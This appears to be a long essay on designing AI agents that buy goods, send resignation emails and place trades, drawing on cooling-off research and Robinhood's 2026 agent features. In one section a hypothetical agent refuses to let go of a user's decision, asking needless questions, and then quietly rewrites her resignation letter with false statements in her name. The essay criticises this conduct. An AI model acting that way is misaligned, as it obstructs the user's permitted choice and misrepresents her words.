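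His other finding matters more to someone designing an agent. Every seller in the survey gave customers written notice of the right to cancel, and some also mentioned it aloud. Of the sellers who never mentioned it, 53% said that customers never canceled, compared with 27% of those who did mention it. The sellers chose whether to mention it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that people overlook a right that appears only in the paperwork. An agent that just files the seller's terms in a folder gives its user about as much notice as the sellers who never mentioned the right aloud.

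These figures probably understate how often people would return a laptop. Contractors often don't start work until the three-day cancellation period is over, and in 1981 about 82% of buyers received the goods only after it had ended, too late to cancel if the goods disappointed them. The EU avoids this problem by starting the period at delivery. Sovern notes that US shops took back goods worth 8.8% of their sales in 2012, though that figure includes unwanted gifts and some fraud.

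### Why people keep what they regret

People become attached to what they own. In an experiment that Sovern describes, researchers gave some people a mug and others a candy bar, then offered each the chance to swap. Of those given a mug, 89% kept it, and of those given a candy bar, 90% kept it. If ownership made no difference, about the same share of each group would have ended up with a mug. People also tend to leave things as they are and to look for reasons why their past choices were right.

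People are also poor at predicting their own follow-through. Someone who buys a jacket because she can return it may expect to have time to do so next week, then find that she is just as busy. In the 1981 consumer survey, most of the dissatisfied buyers who had done nothing said they weren't dissatisfied enough to act, but 27% thought acting would do no good, 27% didn't want to offend the salesperson, and 19% found it too much trouble. There were only 28 such buyers, so the percentages are rough.

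An agent can deal with the trouble and embarrassment of cancelling by filling in the form, booking a courier and writing to the seller. It can't make the user less fond of the laptop, but it can ask whether they want to keep it while they still have the right to cancel. Research by Paul Harrison of Deakin University supports asking directly. He reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* that customers with a cooling-off period didn't change their minds even when they considered the alternative better, and that around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. Asking "Are you keeping the laptop?" is therefore likely to work better than a calendar entry.

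Suppose again that 5% of buyers would lose $300 on a purchase and regret it. If one in ten of them returned it unprompted, the right to cancel would save an average of $1.50 per buyer. If a reminder raised that share to half, it would save $7.50, less postage. The extra $6 would take a few seconds of each of the other buyers' time. Nobody has measured how much an agent's reminder would raise the return rate, but even a small increase would justify those few seconds.

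The right to cancel can also work against the user, because it makes buying feel safe and can persuade people to order things that they then keep. In Sovern's survey, 31% of sellers thought that the right made customers more willing to buy. An agent should mention the right but not use it to talk a hesitant user into buying.

### Who pays for the returns

When Sovern asked sellers what the right to cancel had cost them, 65% said it had cost nothing and 18% said very little. In a 2024 interview with Marketplace, *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*, he still thought that cooling-off periods may do little good but also cost little. The cost is low partly because so few people cancel, and partly because a contractor who hasn't started work has little to take back.

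Returned goods cost more. In an Accenture survey of returned electronics, cited by the business school ESMT Berlin, only 5% of the products were defective. Customers sent back 27% out of buyer's remorse and had found no fault with the other 68%. Shops can't sell a returned laptop as new even if it is unused, so they discount it. If customers return 10 out of 100 laptops and each then sells for €150 less, the shop has to recover about €17 from each of the other 90 customers.

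Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011), in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, model the right to withdraw as a trade-off between letting buyers learn about goods and protecting sellers from the loss in value. Suppose a €900 laptop loses €150 in value once opened. A buyer who hates the keyboard may value it at only €600, so returning it saves her €300, which is more than the shop loses. If she values it at €850, returning it saves her €50 and costs the shop €150, yet in the EU she can still return it and pay only the postage. She owes the shop more only if she has used the laptop more than she needed to try it out.

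Ben-Shahar and Posner find a plausible economic basis for the right, at least as a default that buyer and seller can agree to change. A shopper could then take €20 off in exchange for no returns, much as travelers do with cheap fares. The EU doesn't allow this for the laptop. In Inderst and Hoffmann's model, unregulated sellers allow too few returns, but a compulsory minimum period makes the market more efficient only when firms keep much of the gains from trade, and less efficient otherwise.

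Agents could change this calculation by making returns effortless. *Cooling-Off Hot Deals* argues that the EU right already encourages people to order goods they don't expect to keep, which wastes packaging and transport. Agents that ordered five laptops so that a user could keep one would make this waste much worse, and shops would raise prices or start to block agents. An agent should order one laptop and return it only if the choice turns out badly.

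### A flight and a laptop

A user in Lisbon asks her agent to buy a non-refundable €180 flight to Vienna and a €900 laptop from an online shop in the EU. The laptop is the safer purchase, even though it costs five times as much.

| | Flight | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| EU withdrawal right | None | 14 days from delivery |
| Most she loses by changing her mind | Usually the whole fare | Return postage, if she has only tried it out |
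| What the agent does before paying | Asks, and says that there is no refund | Buys it, if the order is clear |
| What it does afterward | Little, unless the airline offers something | Records the deadline and offers to return it |

Before it books the flight, the agent can look for a refundable fare. Suppose the same seat costs €220 with a full refund if the user cancels. That fare is cheaper on average than the non-refundable one if the chance that she will cancel is above about 18%. The agent knows both prices but has to rely on the user to judge how likely she is to cancel.

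The laptop needs no question if the order was clear. The work comes later:

- **Thursday, October 29:** The agent buys the laptop and keeps the order number and the seller's terms.
- **Tuesday, November 3:** The laptop arrives. The agent tells the user that she can withdraw until the end of November 17, and that she should try the laptop only as she would in a shop.
- **Thursday, November 12:** The agent asks whether she is keeping it.
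- **Monday, November 16:** She says no. The agent sends the notice and saves the seller's acknowledgment, because she would have to prove that she withdrew in time.
- **Monday, November 30:** This is her last day to send the laptop back. The seller's refund is also due, though it can wait until it has the laptop or proof that she has sent it.

In the United States, the rules for the two purchases are nearly reversed. The laptop buyer has no general right of withdrawal, but the Department of Transportation has long required airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to let people cancel within 24 hours without penalty, if they book at least a week before departure. This fits the trade-off that Ben-Shahar and Posner describe, since a seat returned within a day, weeks before the flight, has lost hardly any value. The rule applies to airlines, not travel websites, so an agent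 that books through a travel website to save $5 may give up the 24-hour protection. The agent should check the rules for each purchase rather than rely on a general idea of what is refundable.

### Sending the notice and giving up the right

Withdrawing from a contract is also a commit point, because the user may not be able to buy the item again at the sale price, or the shop may have sold out. The agent should send the notice only if the user has told it to. If she says nothing on November 12, it should treat that as a decision to keep the laptop. She can also give the instruction in advance, for example by telling the agent to return any clothes she hasn't marked as kept after ten days. A hijacked agent could do only limited damage here, since the seller has to send the refund to the original means of payment unless the customer has expressly agreed to another.

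An agent can also give up the user's right to withdraw from a purchase, sometimes with one click. When an EU consumer buys a film or program to download, the seller can ask her to agree to immediate access and acknowledge that she will lose her right to withdraw. An agent trying to finish the task will tick that box, because the download won't start otherwise. It is unsettled whether the agent's tick would count as her express consent, but the seller would argue that it did.

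The user probably wouldn't mind losing the right to cancel a €4 film, and a standing permission for small purchases would cover it. Before downloading a €600 design program, the agent should ask: "If you download this now, you can't cancel the purchase. If you don't download it yet, you have 14 days to change your mind. Do you want to download it now?"

A customer can also lose the right to cancel after delivery, when the agent is no longer involved. For example, she can't return boxed software or certain hygiene products once she has broken the seal. The agent should tell her this before the parcel arrives.

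The laptop buyer keeps her right to cancel even if the agent clicks "I agree" under a line reading "all sales final", because EU consumers can't waive that right by contract. She may still need to insist on it, and the agent can quote the rule to the shop.

An agent that buys thirty things a month shouldn't send a reminder about each one. It should ask only about purchases that might be worth returning, and list the rest with their return deadlines where the user can look them up. For example, it doesn't need to send a separate message about a €12 phone case that costs €6 to send back.

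## Sending a resignation letter or an angry message

A user can't take back a resignation email once her manager has read it. She can apologize or ask to stay, but the manager decides what happens next, so most of the protection has to come before the agent sends the message.

### Twitter's prompt to reconsider

In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, who all worked for Twitter at the time, tested a prompt on 219,052 Twitter users over six weeks in early 2021. An algorithm looked for offensive replies in English, and human reviewers judged 95% of a sample of the replies it flagged to be toxic. The first time someone tried to post a flagged reply, Twitter randomly assigned that person to one of two groups. One group posted as usual. The other got up to two prompts a day, each showing the reply again with buttons to post, edit or delete it.

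Users canceled 9% of the replies that triggered the prompt and revised 22%. But when the researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals, only 37 had become less offensive. Many users had changed nothing of substance or had put asterisks in a swear word. If that sample is representative, users made roughly 8% of all the prompted replies less offensive by revising them.

| What users did | Out of 100 prompted replies |
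|---|---|
| Posted it unchanged | 69 |
| Canceled it | 9 |
| Made it less offensive | 8 |
| Edited it, but left it as offensive | 13 |
| Made it more offensive | 1 |

Users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the others, an average of 5.80 each instead of 6.20, while their total number of replies didn't change significantly. They also wrote fewer offensive drafts later on. The number of people who wrote at least five was 12.9% lower according to the paper's table, though its discussion says 20%. Users canceled 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt and a smaller share each time after that.

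The trial provides much weaker evidence about regret. The researchers expected prompted users to delete fewer tweets afterward, because they would have posted fewer in haste, but found no difference. Users deleted about 18 tweets each during the trial, and the prompt led the average user to cancel only about 0.2 replies. Even if every canceled reply would otherwise have been posted and later deleted out of regret, the drop in deletions would have been too small to detect.

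### Countdowns and faces on Facebook

In *From Facebook Regrets to Facebook Privacy Nudges*, Wang, Leon and colleagues began by asking people about posts they regretted. In one survey, 66 of 321 Facebook users had at least one. Some had posted in anger, some in excitement, and some had forgotten who could see the post. One person complained about a job interview, then realized that former employers were among their Facebook friends. Another expected to regret an insult but posted it anyway because at that moment they "just didn't care," so asking them "Are you sure?" would probably have achieved nothing.

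In a three-week trial in 2012, the researchers gave each of 21 users one of three additions to Facebook:

- Five photos, picked at random, of people who would be able to see the post.
- A ten-second countdown before the post appeared, with buttons to cancel, edit or post at once.
- The same countdown with a comment on the post's tone, such as "Other people may perceive your post as negative."

One woman cancelled a snide remark when the photos included a colleague's face. The countdown annoyed some people, but one man used it to tone down posts in which he was venting. Users mostly disliked the comments on tone, which were based on a list of positive and negative words and missed sarcasm and context. One man responded by posting a profane complaint about the warning.

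A six-week trial with 28 users then combined the photos with the countdown. *Usable Privacy*, a set of lecture slides by Kafalı (2017), reports that users canceled fewer than 1% of their posts and often pressed "Post Now" to skip the wait. Fourteen users liked the feature, ten disliked it and four were indifferent. The countdown applied to every post, and most posts do no harm, so a low cancellation rate doesn't necessarily mean it failed. Cranor, who worked on both trials, notes in *Conducting Usable Security Studies* that regrettable posts are infrequent and that the sample was too small to measure changes in behavior well.

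For an agent, the photos are the most promising of these designs because they show the user something she may have overlooked. Suppose she asks her agent to answer an email thread with "This is the worst plan I've ever seen." Without commenting on her temper, the agent can tell her that the reply will go to twelve people, including the client. That may change her mind, or she may already know and want the client to read it.

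### Mail Goggles and Undo Send

Google tried two different ways to prevent regrettable emails. One was Mail Goggles, an optional feature that Perlow (2008) wrote and introduced in *Gmail Labs*. It made people solve a few simple math problems after they clicked "send," and by default it ran only late at night on weekends. According to eWeek's *Google 'Mail Goggles' Is Latest Frivolous Feature for Gmail*, it set a one-minute limit and displayed the message "Water and bed for you" after a wrong answer.

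Mail Goggles tests the sender's arithmetic, which is a poor measure of whether someone is calm enough to send a message. A sober, angry person who is good at arithmetic would pass, and a calm person who is bad at it might not. The test could still stop someone too drunk to add, and the extra minute might give others time to think. Users also chose this limit, since they had to turn the feature on themselves.

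Gmail's Undo Send delays a message without testing the sender. When Google (2009) introduced it, Gmail waited five seconds before sending an email and showed an "Undo" link during the wait. Its designer built it after emailing the wrong person named Larry. A month later, the wait could be as long as ten seconds, according to *Google's e-mail add-ons are fun* (Krishnan, 2009). A few seconds are enough to notice a wrong name or a missing attachment, but anger usually lasts longer.

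An agent could easily copy Gmail's Undo Send, which held each message for five seconds so the user could cancel it, but the delay only helps while she is looking at the screen. Gmail sent the message even if she closed the window during those five seconds. If the agent finishes an email while she is making dinner, she can't cancel it in time. The agent should wait and show her the finished message when she comes back, unless she has already approved the exact text.

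### Angry words are weak evidence

Twitter's prompt was triggered by offensive language and was meant mainly to reduce the harm such language does to other people. But a resignation can be a serious mistake even if the letter is polite, and someone who writes a furious one because her employer hasn't paid her for two months may be making a good decision.

Suppose that 10% of the people who ask an agent to send a resignation letter would regret it, and that angry words appear in 60% of their letters but only 30% of everyone else's. Out of 1,000 letters, 330 would be angry, and the senders would regret 60 of those. An agent that questioned every angry letter would needlessly bother the other 270 senders, about 82% of the people it questioned. It would also miss the 40 people who resigned politely and regretted it. These figures are invented, but the agent would face the same difficulty whenever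 most people who resign mean it.

Waiting can also hurt the user. She may need to give notice today to start a new job on time. Under English law, an employee who resigns because of a serious breach of contract by her employer can treat the resignation as a dismissal, but she may lose that right if she keeps working too long after the breach.

As with a purchase, what the user has said before can help the agent decide whether to offer a delay. Suppose she asks it on Thursday night to send her resignation letter. The agent has a reason to offer a delay if she asked on Monday for help preparing for a promotion interview, and a reason not to if she spent Monday asking about notice periods.

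### Whether a resignation can be taken back

The UK Labour Law Blog (2024) observes that employees who quit in anger may regret it within hours or even minutes. The main English authority on such cases is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *R Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023). Mr. Omar, a supervisor at an advice charity, resigned verbally during an argument with his manager on February 19, 2020. BDBF's *Holding an employee to a “heat of the moment” resignation* reports that this was his third angry resignation in three weeks.

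*Resignations in the heat of the moment reconsidered* (5 Essex, 2023) reports that the charity's chief executive met the employee later that day and recognized that he wanted to stay. Two days later, the charity told him that his manager no longer wanted to work with him and that the resignation stood. He agreed to confirm the resignation in writing but never did, and on February 23 he asked in writing to withdraw it. *When is a resignation not a resignation* (Hadfield, 2023) explains that the charity refused and treated him as having given a month's notice.

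An employment tribunal rejected his claim for unfair dismissal, but he won his appeal because the tribunal should have asked whether a reasonable employer, in all the circumstances, would have thought that he "really intended" to resign and was in his right mind, according to Thompsons' *Intention to resign* (2023). If not, he hadn't resigned, and the charity may have dismissed him. If he did mean it at the time, he couldn't withdraw his resignation without the charity's consent. The appeal didn't settle whether he had never really intended to resign or had intended to and then changed his mind. A new tribunal would consider that, according to Wards' *Had second thoughts about resigning after a row at work?*

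The ruling is less useful to someone who resigns by email. Omar shouted his resignation in the middle of an argument, and his employer could see the state he was in. An email with a leaving date and the correct notice period looks much more deliberate, even if the sender dictated it in tears. An agent can produce such an email in seconds, so it may make a rash resignation harder to undo.

American employees usually have even less protection. Under at-will employment, the default in nearly every state, either side can end the job at any time for almost any lawful reason. An employer generally doesn't have to let an employee withdraw her resignation, and even if it does, it could lawfully dismiss her the next day. Some public employees and people with individual or union contracts have stronger rights. For everyone else, whether they meant to resign matters much less, so it is more useful for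 an agent to check before sending the letter.

### The email, step by step

At 9:40 p.m. on Thursday, November 19, Ruth, who works in Manchester, tells her agent: "Email Martin and say I'm resigning. I'm tired of taking the blame for his mistakes." The agent can see her email and her employment contract.

Ruth's contacts include Martin Hale, her manager, and Martin Hall, a customer. The agent picks Hale and shows his full name and job title. Ruth's contract requires four weeks' notice, so her last day would be December 17. If the agent can't find the contract, it should say so and leave the date for her to fill in. The agent also checks that the email has no attachments, since she hasn't asked for any.

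**The agent should name one consequence Ruth may not know.** Her contract gives a £3,000 bonus only to employees who aren't under notice on November 30. The agent should mention this because the loss is large and certain and depends on the date she sends the email. It shouldn't add that jobs are scarce or that Martin may be upset, because she knows her situation better than the agent does.

**Offer a later time once.** The agent shows her a single screen:

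> To Martin Hale, your manager. No attachments.
>
> "I'm resigning. My last day will be Thursday 17 December. I'm tired of taking the blame for your mistakes."
>
> If you give notice before 1 December, you lose your £3,000 bonus.
>
> [Send now] [Send tomorrow at 8 a.m.] [Choose another time] [Edit]

The agent can offer to send the letter later without guessing at Ruth's mood, since many people prefer not to send work email at night. If she chooses a later time, the agent has to change her leaving date too. A letter sent on Friday would make her last day December 18, and one sent on December 1 would make it December 29. The agent should show her the new date before it schedules the email, and make the email easy to cancel until it is sent.

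A scheduled email goes out unless Ruth stops it. If she would rather decide again in the morning, the agent should save a draft instead. The two are easy to confuse, so if the agent schedules the email, it should tell her, "This will go at 8 a.m. unless you cancel it."

If Ruth presses "Send now," the agent sends exactly the text on the screen and tells her it has done so. It can first hold the email for 30 seconds and show an "Undo" button, since she is there to use it. It shouldn't ask for her reasons. If her first message had been "I know about the bonus, send it tonight," the agent would only have needed to check the name and the date.

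### The same email, handled badly

A worse agent asks Ruth whether she is sure. When she says yes, it suggests that she sleep on it. She declines, and it asks whether she has talked to anyone about this, then whether she would like help preparing for a conversation with Martin. These questions tell her nothing new and only make it more tiring to resign.

The agent finally sends this:

> Dear Martin, after careful thought, I have decided to pursue new opportunities. Thank you for your support. My last day will be 17 December.

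The letter is more polite than Ruth's, and if the agent had shown it to her, she might have preferred it. But the agent has falsely said, in her name, that she gave the decision careful thought, is grateful, and has a new opportunity. It has also removed her reason for leaving, which could matter if she later claims that her employer's treatment forced her out. And if she wants to withdraw the resignation on Friday, the phrase "after careful thought" will make it harder for her to argue that she never meant to resign.

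People can reasonably ask an agent to make a letter more polite, and many will. The agent can also offer once to suggest another wording, as long as it keeps the original and sends whichever version the user picks. If a sentence could cause her trouble, such as an accusation of theft that she can't prove, the agent should point it out and explain why. The accusation could also harm Martin, so the agent may have reason to decline to send it, but it should tell her so rather than quietly delete it.

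## Placing trades

A user who regrets buying options can sell them, but only at the market price at that time. Options also expire, so holding them in the hope of a recovery can turn a partial loss into a total one. An agent can place an order for options seconds after the user thinks of it. Researchers have studied what happened when earlier technology made trading easier, and many of their findings should worry people who design agents.

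### Frequent trading and attention

In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) studied 66,465 households with accounts at a US discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. Before costs, frequent and infrequent traders earned about the same, so the cost of trading explains most of the difference.

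Many US brokers no longer charge commission on stock trades, but frequent traders still pay the spread, the gap between the price at which they can buy and the price at which they can sell. The spread is usually tiny for a large company's shares but can be substantial for options.

Easy trading may also change what people buy. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found that users of Robinhood, a US trading app, bought attention-grabbing stocks more than other retail investors did. When the app stopped working, trading in those stocks fell disproportionately. The stocks that users bought most heavily on a given day did 4.7% worse than expected, on average, over the next 20 trading days. The researchers attribute the pattern partly to users' inexperience and partly to the app's design.

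An agent could weaken this effect, since it can compare thousands of stocks instead of the few at the top of a list. But it could also automate the effect. Robinhood plans to offer data services for its agents, including a "Viral Stocks Detector" that tracks social media chatter for $8 a month. A user who tells an agent to buy whatever the detector finds would not have to notice the stock first.

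Making trades easy to place isn't harmful in itself. Someone who puts $200 a month into an index fund benefits from being able to tell an agent to do it in one sentence, and an agent that questioned her every month would only make saving harder.

### Points, prizes and notifications

In *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), the Ontario Securities Commission tested which app features make people trade more by randomly giving 2,430 Canadians different versions of a simulated trading app. Participants who earned points for trading made 39% more trades than the control group, although the points were worth almost nothing. Those who saw a list of the most-traded stocks traded those stocks 14% more.

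In a similar test with about 9,000 people, reported in *Digital engagement practices* (2024), the UK's FCA found that push notifications raised the number of trades by 11% and entry into a prize draw by 12%. People in both experiments traded on simulated platforms and weren't risking their savings, so the effects may differ in size in real accounts. But participants were randomly assigned, so the features probably caused the extra trading.

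An agent has many chances to encourage more trading in conversation. Asking "Want to see what else is moving today?" after completing an order serves the same purpose as a push notification. The agent should report only that the order went through.

### Limits and waits that regulators have added

Contracts for difference (CFDs) let people bet on an asset's price without owning it, usually with leverage. At 30 to 1, a customer who puts up £1,000 gains or loses as if she had invested £30,000, so a fall of just over 3% wipes out her stake. The EU's securities regulator reported that 74–89% of retail CFD accounts typically lost money. In 2018 it capped leverage at levels ranging from 30 to 1 for major currencies to 2 to 1 for cryptocurrencies, and the FCA adopted permanent UK limits in 2019. Firms must also tell customers what share of the firm's retail accounts lose money, and customers can't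 lose more than they have in the account.

The best evidence on such limits comes from the United States, which capped leverage on retail currency trading in 2010. In *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?*, Heimer and Simsek (2019) compared US traders with European traders whom the cap didn't cover. The cap reduced trading volume by 23% and the losses of highly leveraged traders by 40%. Most warnings have a much smaller effect, but the cap also applied to people who understood leverage and wanted it.

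The FCA's rules for marketing cryptocurrency, which took effect in October 2023, rely more on making customers think than on caps. A firm must warn each new customer by name and ask how they would feel about losing the money. The customer must then wait at least 24 hours and choose to continue afterward. Before taking an order, the firm must also check that the customer has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. Because the wait applies only at the start, it doesn't delay later trades or train customers to ignore it.

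The FCA's 2024 review of how firms were applying the rules can show whether a firm hides the warning or rushes people through the test, but not whether customers lose less money. Comparing results from before and after the rules would mislead, since far more people buy cryptocurrency when its price is rising. A fair test would compare similar customers with and without the wait and include what they bought elsewhere.

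An agent could probably pass the knowledge test on the user's behalf, but the firm still wouldn't know whether the user understood cryptocurrency. The agent should leave the test to the user, for the same reason that it shouldn't tick a broker's box saying the user understands the risk.

### Robinhood's agents and their controls

On May 27, 2026, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents operate other services. At first the agents could trade only stocks, but Robinhood soon added options and later cryptocurrency.

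In September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app, for people who don't want to set up their own. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models and give instructions as simple as "Buy $200 of Ford stock." Roberts wrote that all of the roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood said the agents were "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers." A Chinese account of Robinhood's investor call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), reports that by late October chief executive Vlad Tenev was saying customers could trade with an agent inside the app.

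The main safeguard is a separate account. The customer decides how much to put in, and the agent can trade only with that money. Customers can also limit the size of each trade. This doesn't cap their total losses, just as a £50 limit on each purchase doesn't cap total spending. But if the agent only buys assets outright, customers can't lose more than the account balance.

| Control | Robinhood's built-in agent | The customer's own agent |
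|---|---|---|
| Money it can trade | The separate account only | The separate account only |
| Approval of each trade | On by default, and the customer can turn it off | Not yet available to every customer in November |
| What it can read | Portfolio data | Positions, balances, order history and account numbers for every Robinhood account |
| Stopping it | The customer can turn approval back on or switch off a running strategy | One tap disconnects it |

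Roberts describes approval of each trade as something customers opt into, but it is on by default for the built-in agents, according to Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*. That default is sensible, and Robinhood chose it despite having a financial reason to prefer fewer obstacles to trading. Robinhood charges no commission on stocks or stock options and instead receives payments from the trading firms it sends orders to, as The Information explains. Options brought in $399 million of its $867 million in transaction revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump* (2026). Every options trade that a customer abandons at the approval screen can therefore cost Robinhood money.

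Customers who connect their own agents get less protection. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns them that an agent can trade without confirmation if they have told it to act without asking. They get a push notification after each trade, which helps them spot a mistake but not prevent it.

Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which turns an instruction into a standing strategy. A Loop could check the market each morning and trade if certain conditions hold, or look for opportunities all night. At the end of October, Robinhood still listed Loops as "coming soon."

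Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase among the other brokers that let customers connect their own agents. Finder, a comparison site, adds Webull, where agents can also trade futures and event contracts, but says Public keeps its AI inside its own app. SoFi's tool runs strategies the customer has already reviewed, so the AI has less freedom to decide what to buy.

### Small accounts, busy trading and no results

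Robinhood had more than 70,000 agent accounts in early July and more than 150,000 by late September. Finder, citing Robinhood, later reported about 200,000 customers. That is about 0.7% of the 28.9 million customers with funded accounts at the end of October (Robinhood, 2026). Tenev put the assets in agent accounts at over $250 million, so the average account holds roughly $1,250 to $1,700.

These sums suggest that most people are trying the agents out rather than handing over their savings. A Robinhood executive similarly told The Information in July that some customers were using the agents mainly for research, while others were comparing an agent's results with their own or having several agents compete.

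Customers with agent accounts seem to trade often. According to Finder, they had traded more than $1.6 billion. If about half of that was buying, then in under six months they bought assets worth more than three times the money in the accounts. The average household in Barber and Odean's study replaced about 75% of its portfolio in a year. The comparison is rough, because a few very active accounts could explain much of the volume, and Robinhood's "notional" figure may count options by the value of the shares they cover, not the price paid. Still, it gives Robinhood a reason to check whether customers trade more after they start using agents.

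Robinhood says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, and Roberts describes these uses as transactions. But the number of trades is probably far lower, because agents also use the tools to look up share prices and check balances.

None of these figures shows whether customers made money. The Information said in July that it was too early to judge how well the agents traded. Screenshots from people whose agents did well would mostly reflect luck. Robinhood could show how customers did overall by publishing returns after costs for all agent accounts, including closed ones.

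### Who answers for an agent's trades

Robinhood states in its terms that customers assume all risk for orders their agents place, and that it does not supervise or audit the agents. Roberts reports that Robinhood doesn't consider hosting an agent to be financial advice, and compares acting on an agent's suggestions to asking the internet or a friend.

This argument is strong when a customer says "Buy $200 of Ford stock" and the agent buys it, but weaker when the customer asks what to buy. Robinhood chooses which models the built-in agent can use, gives it market data, sells it extra information and earns money from the resulting trade. A person who did all that would look a lot like a broker, who must act in the customer's best interest when making recommendations. It is still uncertain how regulators will treat the agent.

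FINRA had already named AI agents as a new risk in its supervisory report for 2026. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* summarizes FINRA's warnings. Agents might act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, leak sensitive data or make decisions that are hard to trace. General-purpose agents may also lack the knowledge for complex financial work. FINRA recommended that brokers build in safeguards, record what agents do and decide where a person needs to be involved.

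On June 23, a group of House Democrats sent 13 questions to Paul Atkins, chair of the SEC, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026). A press release the next day, Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), lists eight members, led by Foster and Brad Sherman. They asked:

- whether the SEC had consulted brokers and AI companies, and whether it had formally approved any launch (questions 1 and 2);
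- what safeguards it requires or recommends, such as funding limits, order-size limits, approval of trades and records of what happened (3 and 5);
- what liability AI developers bear, when they or their agents must register, and whether they must act in the user's best interest (4, 7 and 8);
- whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent (6);
- whether the SEC has analyzed if particular models can comply with securities law (9);
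- what rules cover developers' use and sale of customers' financial information (10);
- whether similar agents could move markets by trading alike, or act on false, outdated or manipulated information (11 and 12);
- whether the SEC has enough power to deal with all this, or needs Congress to act (13).

The members also urged the SEC to revive a 2023 proposal, withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive technology. They asked for answers by July 31. In November, Finder still described the rules as unfinished and mentioned the deadline but no reply.

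The fifth question is the most useful for designers because it covers several safeguards that would protect a customer from a bad order. But the eighth concerns a best-interest duty, which a cautious provider might use to justify refusing any risky trade, just as it might use a trustee's duty of loyalty.

### The $40,000 options order

On the morning of Monday, November 16, Daniel tells his agent, "Put $40,000 into Halden Motors calls for January." A call option is the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. Halden, an invented company, is trading at $50 a share.

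The instruction leaves out the strike, which affects how likely Daniel is to lose everything. The agent should show him two or three strikes, with the option's price at each, and wait for his choice before asking permission to buy. In Pochampally's experiments, models acted less reliably on a "yes" when one message had asked for both permission and a missing fact.

Daniel picks the $55 option. It costs $2 per share, or $200 per contract, so $40,000 buys 200 contracts. But a beginner might have meant to buy options covering $40,000 worth of Halden shares, which would take only eight contracts and cost $1,600. Showing Daniel both the number of contracts and the total price gives him a chance to notice if that is what he meant.

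Because he is buying options, the most he can lose is the $40,000 he pays, plus any fees. People who sell options can lose much more than they receive, so the agent would have to work out a seller's maximum loss differently. If Halden is at or below $55 on January 15, the contracts expire worthless. For him to break even, it has to rise 14% in two months, to $57.

The agent can also see that Daniel has $50,000 across his Robinhood accounts, so the order would use 80% of it. It can't tell how much he has elsewhere, so it should describe the order as a share of his Robinhood holdings, not as most of his savings.

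Robinhood's tools for stock orders let an agent simulate an order and receive warnings before it uses a separate tool to place it, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. An agent with a similar tool for options should run the simulation first, so that anything the broker flags appears in the same question:

> Buy 200 Halden Motors calls for $40,000?
>
> $55 strike, expiring Friday 15 January. You will pay no more than $2.00 per share.
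>
> If Halden is at or below $55 that day, you lose the whole $40,000. It is at $50 now.
>
> This is 80% of what you hold at Robinhood.
>
> [Buy for $40,000] [Change the order] [Don't buy]

The question is well worth asking. At the 2% error rate from the earlier examples, it prevents an average loss of about $109 even if Daniel is no more alert than Anthropic's testers, and his time costs $0.17.

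If he presses "Buy," the agent places the order. It shouldn't ask again, suggest an index fund or add a paragraph about diversification. People complain that a model "fights" them when it does this kind of thing. If the price rises to $2.20 before the order goes through, the agent should tell him and let him decide whether to pay more.

An undo button wouldn't protect him well here. Suppose the most he can sell the options for is $1.90. If he changed his mind a minute after buying, he would get back $38,000 and lose $2,000, even if the share price hadn't moved.

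Two changes to the story would alter what the agent does. If Daniel had written "Buy 200 January $55 calls at $2, and I know I could lose it all," he would have answered almost everything on the screen. If he had turned approvals off, the agent could run the broker's checks and place the order.

If he had said an hour earlier that he needed to win back $6,000 he lost that day, the agent would have better evidence that he wasn't thinking clearly. It could add one line: "Earlier you said you wanted to win back today's $6,000. Do you still want to use the full $40,000?" If he says yes, the agent should place the trade. Forcing him to wait would be hard to justify while the market is open and the price is moving.

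If the options exchange is closed at 11 p.m., Daniel's order can't go through until morning, so the agent can save it as a draft and ask him to confirm shortly before trading starts. He loses almost nothing by waiting. Overnight closures may become rarer, since Robinhood already lets customers trade many stocks around the clock on weekdays and plans to add weekends, subject to regulatory review.

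### A strategy that trades while the user sleeps

Asking for approval works for Daniel's order because he places it once and is there to answer. Asking before every trade would defeat the purpose of a strategy that trades at 3 a.m. One of Robinhood's examples is an instruction to buy $100 of a stock every time its price drops 2% or more in a day. The user makes the main decision when she sets the rule, so the agent should focus on explaining the rule before it starts trading.

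A limit on each trade would help her very little. Suppose the stock falls 2% every day for 30 trading days, and the agent buys exactly $100 of it each day, as she instructed. It spends $3,000 on shares that end up worth about $2,273, a loss of about $727. With a loss limit of $500, it would have stopped after 24 purchases.

That limit should count the fall in value of shares she still holds, because otherwise an agent that never sells a losing stock would never reach it. The broker, not the model, should enforce it. When the account reaches the limit, the broker should cancel open orders, block new ones and tell her. It should sell what she already holds only if she chose that in advance, because a forced sale after a sharp drop may be what she wants to avoid.

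A loss limit can't guarantee that she loses no more than $500, because a stock that closes at $50 can open the next morning at $35, and an option can lose nearly all its value overnight. The most she can lose is the money in the separate account. Robinhood's September announcement doesn't list a loss limit among its safety controls, so for now the simplest protection is to put in only as much as she can afford to lose.

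She should also be able to turn off approvals for this strategy alone. If the setting covered the whole account, letting the agent make $100 purchases overnight would also let it place a $40,000 options order without asking. A morning summary would be more useful than a notification for every trade, but she should get an immediate alert if the strategy stops or does something unusual.

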